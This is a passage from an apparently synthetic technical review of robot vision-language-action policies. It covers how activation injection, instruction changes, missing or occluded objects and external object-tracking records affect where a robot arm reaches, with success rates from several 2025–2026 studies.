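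The policy's representation of the target's position should also be a belief. If the policy uses it to reach for a mug, shifting the mug's represented position ten centimetres to the left should send the hand ten centimetres too far left, and shifting the hand's represented position by the same amount should send the hand to the right. The study edited only the wrist and the gripper, so it doesn't show whether the position subspace guides the reach.

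Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced far more of the computation. They mainly studied π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence that joins a VLM to an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements. They recorded the expert's activations while the policy carried out task A. Then they gave the policy a different scene and task B, and at every step overwrote the activations of all 50 action tokens in layers 16 and 17 with the recorded ones. The arm followed the path for task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in 2.6%. Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect.

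Among the other policies, the rate was above 96% for OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, 57.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These rates exclude steps where the movement was about equally similar to both tasks, which made up 60% of X-VLA's steps. GR00T's rate was only 6.7% when measured by the velocity of the hand instead.

In a test on a real robot arm, injecting activations recorded during a task with blocks made the robot do that task in all 26 trials in which the instruction concerned a plush toy. The reverse injection worked in 18 of 26 trials. Without an injection, the robot never did the wrong task. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials with injected activations, the hand went to the old position and closed on empty air if nothing was there. Without the injection, the hand went to the object's new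 position.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies learn motor programs tied to coordinates in the workspace. The injection is weak evidence for this, because even a policy that tracked every object perfectly would go to the old place with these activations injected. The expert in π0.5 has 18 layers, so layers 16 and 17 are very close to the output, and overwriting them at every step is almost the same as replaying recorded commands. The injection does show that the late activations specify a path through space and don't adjust it to the object in view. The trials without injection suggest that earlier parts of the network had used the object's actual position to choose the path, at least for shifts of this size.

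### What the instruction changes

A robot policy may head for the same object even when the instruction names a different one on the table. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two VLA policies and two policies that also learn to predict video. The tests kept the scene the same and changed the object named in the instruction, for example from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce. In simulation, the robot headed for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 still went for the original object in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

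Linear probes identified the newly named target almost perfectly, but they read the instruction tokens, which contain the target's name. Their success mostly shows that the name could still be read from those tokens after processing, not that the policy had connected it to the right object in the image. In one example, attention from the words for the barbecue sauce stayed on the tomato sauce.

Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on robot data changes how the instruction tokens are organised. Before fine-tuning, the tokens differed mainly by target. Afterwards, in most layers, they differed more by scene, although a probe could still recover the target. This is consistent with a policy that has learned to map familiar scenes directly to familiar actions. The researchers don't claim that the reorganisation causes the errors.

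Policies do respond to language, however. The table shows how often π0.5 completed the original task when the instruction changed. It covers two sets of LIBERO tasks: "Object", where the scene usually reveals the task, and "Goal", where it doesn't.

| Instruction | Object (%) | Goal (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.2 | 98.0 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Nouns replaced at random | 96.6 | 81.5 | Jiang and colleagues |
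| Unrelated sentence | 64.9 | 11.7 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Correct | 91.0 | 92.6 | Grant and colleagues |
| Empty | 31.6 | 5.8 | Grant and colleagues |

Grant and colleagues argue that policies need language only when the scene alone doesn't determine the task. Results across the two sets support this, but the effect varies greatly between policies. With an empty instruction on the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96.0% of the time and SmolVLA never did. A drop in success doesn't show that a policy uses the meaning of the words, since any unusual input might disrupt it. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

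Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for smaller effects inside the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They altered instructions from recorded demonstrations and estimated how much each layer's response to the change affected the predicted movement. Replacing a noun with the name of something absent from the scene had little effect, which fits Jiang and colleagues' results with random nouns for the same two policies on most LIBERO tasks. Removing the instruction had a large effect, and so did reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right". GR00T responded more to changes of noun than of verb, while π0.5 tended slightly the other way.

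The results for GR00T are more reliable than those for π0.5. The main method approximates the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Its estimates correlated with the results of actual interventions at 0.946 for GR00T, compared with 0.089 for π0.5. For directions in π0.5, the estimated and actual effects even had opposite signs.

All three studies find that the instruction affects the policy's internal computation, but they differ on how much the object's name matters. Changing the name often had little effect in the tests by Jiang and colleagues and by Wulff and Cangelosi. But when Grant and colleagues named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5's success rate fell from 93% to 50% on the Object tasks and from 97% to 0% on the Goal tasks. The studies measure different things, which may explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues count which object the robot goes for, while Grant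 and colleagues mostly count completed tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi compare predicted movements with the original demonstration, and a word can change a predicted movement without changing which object the hand reaches. They never let the robot act on the altered instruction.

The studies also differ in what they treat as ambiguous. In Jiang and colleagues' scenes, six objects are within reach, so a person would need the instruction to know which one to take, but the scene is not ambiguous for a policy that has always taken the tomato sauce there. Grant and colleagues restored the choice of goal in four of five policies without any instruction, by editing the VLM's activations at the instruction's positions. So those policies do have a route from language to action, even if a familiar scene can override it.

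The strong effect of directions may be relevant to identity, because "the left plate" distinguishes two plates of the same kind, which the noun alone can't do. But like a VLM's position IDs, the phrase identifies a plate only by its current position.

### Reaching for something that is gone

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, removed a bottle of salad dressing from a scene and told the robot to pick it up. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper. When alphabet soup stood there instead, the robot picked up the soup. These are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often each happened. *LIBERO-PRO* also measured success as objects were moved away from their usual positions. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the shift exceeded 0.2 in the benchmark's distance units, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4.

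In these trials, the policy reached for an absent bottle in a spot where it had never seen that bottle. The only basis for the reach was that bottles had stood there during training. This suggests that the familiar scene triggered a memorised movement. The policy may instead represent a bottle at the usual place and reach for it as a person might reach for a light switch in the dark. Both explanations involve knowledge about bottles in general, or about this kind of kitchen. The reach can therefore look like object permanence without requiring a record of one particular bottle.

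A robot policy may fail to reach a displaced object even when it represents the object's position fairly well. *ProbeAct* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared the object position that a probe read from OpenVLA-OFT with the place where the hand first closed, over 300 episodes with altered layouts. In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 centimetres on average and the hand by 7.8. In failures, the probe was off by about 10 centimetres and the hand by 34.9. The probe is a four-layer network trained on 50,000 examples, so it may be partly working out the position itself. Still, the policy had much of the information needed to aim the hand and didn't use it.

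Xu's study found something similar for weight. When he made containers heavier in simulation and signalled this by naming or showing their contents, most of the six policies he tested lifted them the same way as before and succeeded less often. The few that changed their movements did so according to the wording or the picture. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but none of the policies did.

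To separate a memorised movement from memory for an object, a test needs a policy with a memory and an object that starts somewhere unusual. Suppose that in training the mug has always stood on the right of the table. In the test, the robot sees it on the left before an opaque cover hides it:

| What happens next | Memorised movement | Stored trace | Index that passes to the cover |
|---|---|---|---|
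| The cover stays where it is | Reaches right | Reaches left | Reaches left |
| The covered mug slides to the middle | Reaches right | Reaches left | Reaches for the middle |
| An identical covered mug trades places with it | Reaches right | Reaches left | Follows the original mug |

For the last row, the second mug should start in the middle so that all three predictions differ. The trace in the table keeps the mug's last visible position, but a trace that the policy updates from the cover's motion would again behave like an index. The experiment should also include trials in which someone removes the mug in plain view before placing the cover. A policy that still reaches under the cover may be responding to the cover instead of remembering the mug.

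The current-frame policies can pass this test only by luck. For a policy with a memory, the experimenter could also replace the stored history with one from an episode where the mug started in the middle. If the hand then goes to the middle, the stored history guides the reach. The replacement has to happen in the memory, well before the last layers of the action network, or it would have the same weakness as Grant and colleagues' injection.

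### Objects that are partly hidden

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, placed extra objects between the camera and the things the robot needed to see. Their benchmark has 2,000 such scenes. They measured how much of an object was hidden as

S = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full,

where A_full is the area the object covers in the image without the obstacle and A_visible is the area that remains. If a mug covers 400 pixels and 100 stay visible, S is 0.75. The table shows average success when the policies had only the main camera:

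| Policy | Original LIBERO (%) | With obstacles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 92.65 | 40.65 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.75 | 47.95 |
| π0 | 89.25 | 49.30 |
| π0.5 | 90.00 | 40.55 |
| UniVLA | 88.25 | 57.10 |
| Viewpoint Imagination | 90.75 | 65.05 |

The obstacle is there from the start, and the benchmark excludes scenes in which the target is almost invisible, so a policy has to recognise and locate an object from the part that shows. This is closer to the grouping problem than to object permanence. The large drops are not failures of memory, because the robot never gets an unobstructed view that it could remember. Some of the loss may also come from the unfamiliar extra object, because policies depend strongly on familiar scenes.

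Adding a second camera on the robot's wrist raised success by 22.1 to 45.5 points with obstacles, compared with 2.2 to 8.3 points on the original tasks. The last policy in the table, which Li and colleagues built on UniVLA's world model, generates an image of what the wrist camera would see and uses it to choose an action. With a real wrist image instead, it reached 74.00%. A generated view can fill in the likely shape of a half-hidden mug, but it can't show which of two identical mugs is behind the obstacle, because the current frame doesn't contain that information.

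### Identity supplied from outside

Because policies do this poorly, engineers often track objects in separate software. ProbeAct has to determine whether an object has moved with the hand, so it must link the positions its probe reads in successive frames. The probe can't link them itself because its outputs have no fixed order. During training, the outputs are paired with the true positions in whichever way gives the smallest error, so the first output can be the mug in one frame and the bowl in the next. A separate tracker therefore matches new positions to existing tracks by minimising the distances between them. It rejects jumps larger than an object could make between frames and starts a new track for any unmatched position.

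Only these tracks distinguish two identical moka pots. The method relies on the same continuity condition as Liu and Lee's shell games, and it has no obvious way to re-identify a pot that disappears for a while and comes back somewhere else. That pot would look like a new object.

When ProbeAct detects a failed grasp, it pushes the hand away from the spot and lets the policy try again. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on a benchmark of altered scenes from 69.6% to 74.1%. The largest gains came when the robot's starting pose changed (31.9% to 40.3%) or the camera moved (56.4% to 63.8%). Zhang and colleagues did not test the system without its tracker, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on tracking object identity. No success rate in this setup could show that the policy itself links an object across frames, because ProbeAct's tracker does the linking.

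*Closing the Loop in Humanoid VLA* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy an external record of the objects in its task. For each role, such as "target" or "destination", the system keeps an entry with the object's 3D position, its size, how visible it is and how it relates to other objects. It fills in the entries using a depth camera and SAM 3, a program that outlines objects matching a description. The action network receives up to eight of these entries as extra tokens. If something hides the object, the system keeps its entry but marks it as uncertain and may look again. The system also uses the entries to check separately whether each step has worked.

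On a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, this raised success over eight kinds of task from 39 of 80 trials to 71 of 80. Stacking three cups improved most, from 1 in 10 to 8 in 10. Tests on four of the harder tasks show how much each part contributed:

| Version | Successes out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 15 |
| With the check only | 22 |
| With the object tokens only | 31 |
| With both | 34 |

The object tokens clearly help, but their persistence may not be the reason. They also give the action network accurate 3D positions from a depth camera, which the basic policy doesn't receive, and Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to use them. A fair test of persistence would compare the system with a version that erases every entry before each step and rebuilds it from the current image. If that version did as well, the benefit would come from better measurements. Keeping an entry for a role,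 such as "target", also doesn't guarantee that it always describes the same object. If SAM 3 outlined a different cup that fit the same description, the entry would remain but would now describe the new cup.

Other systems keep a more explicit record of each object. *Where Memory Belongs* (2026) describes a tracker that records, in a ledger outside the policy, where each object comes to rest and when something covers it. On RoboMME, a benchmark for robots with memory, the system succeeded 64.3% of the time, compared with 45.9% for the best earlier method, and it also scored highest on the tests of object permanence. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives its policy something close to a bare index. When the robot's arm hides an object, the system sets the object's geometry to zero but keeps a record of whether it is the target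 and how long ago it was last visible.

*Learning to Compose* (2026) has a model check identity before the robot grasps anything. The model compares an image from the start of the task, with the object marked, to another with the current candidate marked, and judges whether both show the same physical object. The prompt includes a warning that looking alike isn't enough and a suggestion to use nearby objects that haven't moved as landmarks. The system skips this check if it already has a confirmed, unchanged match. Landmarks would help distinguish two identical mugs only if the mugs had stayed put. If they had traded places between the two images, the landmarks would point to the wrong mug.

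These systems' success shows that an action network can use an object record when it has one. It doesn't show that the policy lacks such information without the record, since ProbeAct's measurements found position information that the policy wasn't using. An experimenter could test what a policy relies on by swapping the record's entries for two identical cups halfway through a task and leaving the images unchanged. If the hand went to the other cup, the policy would be following the external record. If it stayed with the first cup, the policy would be using the images or something it had kept itself, and blanking the earlier frames would show which.
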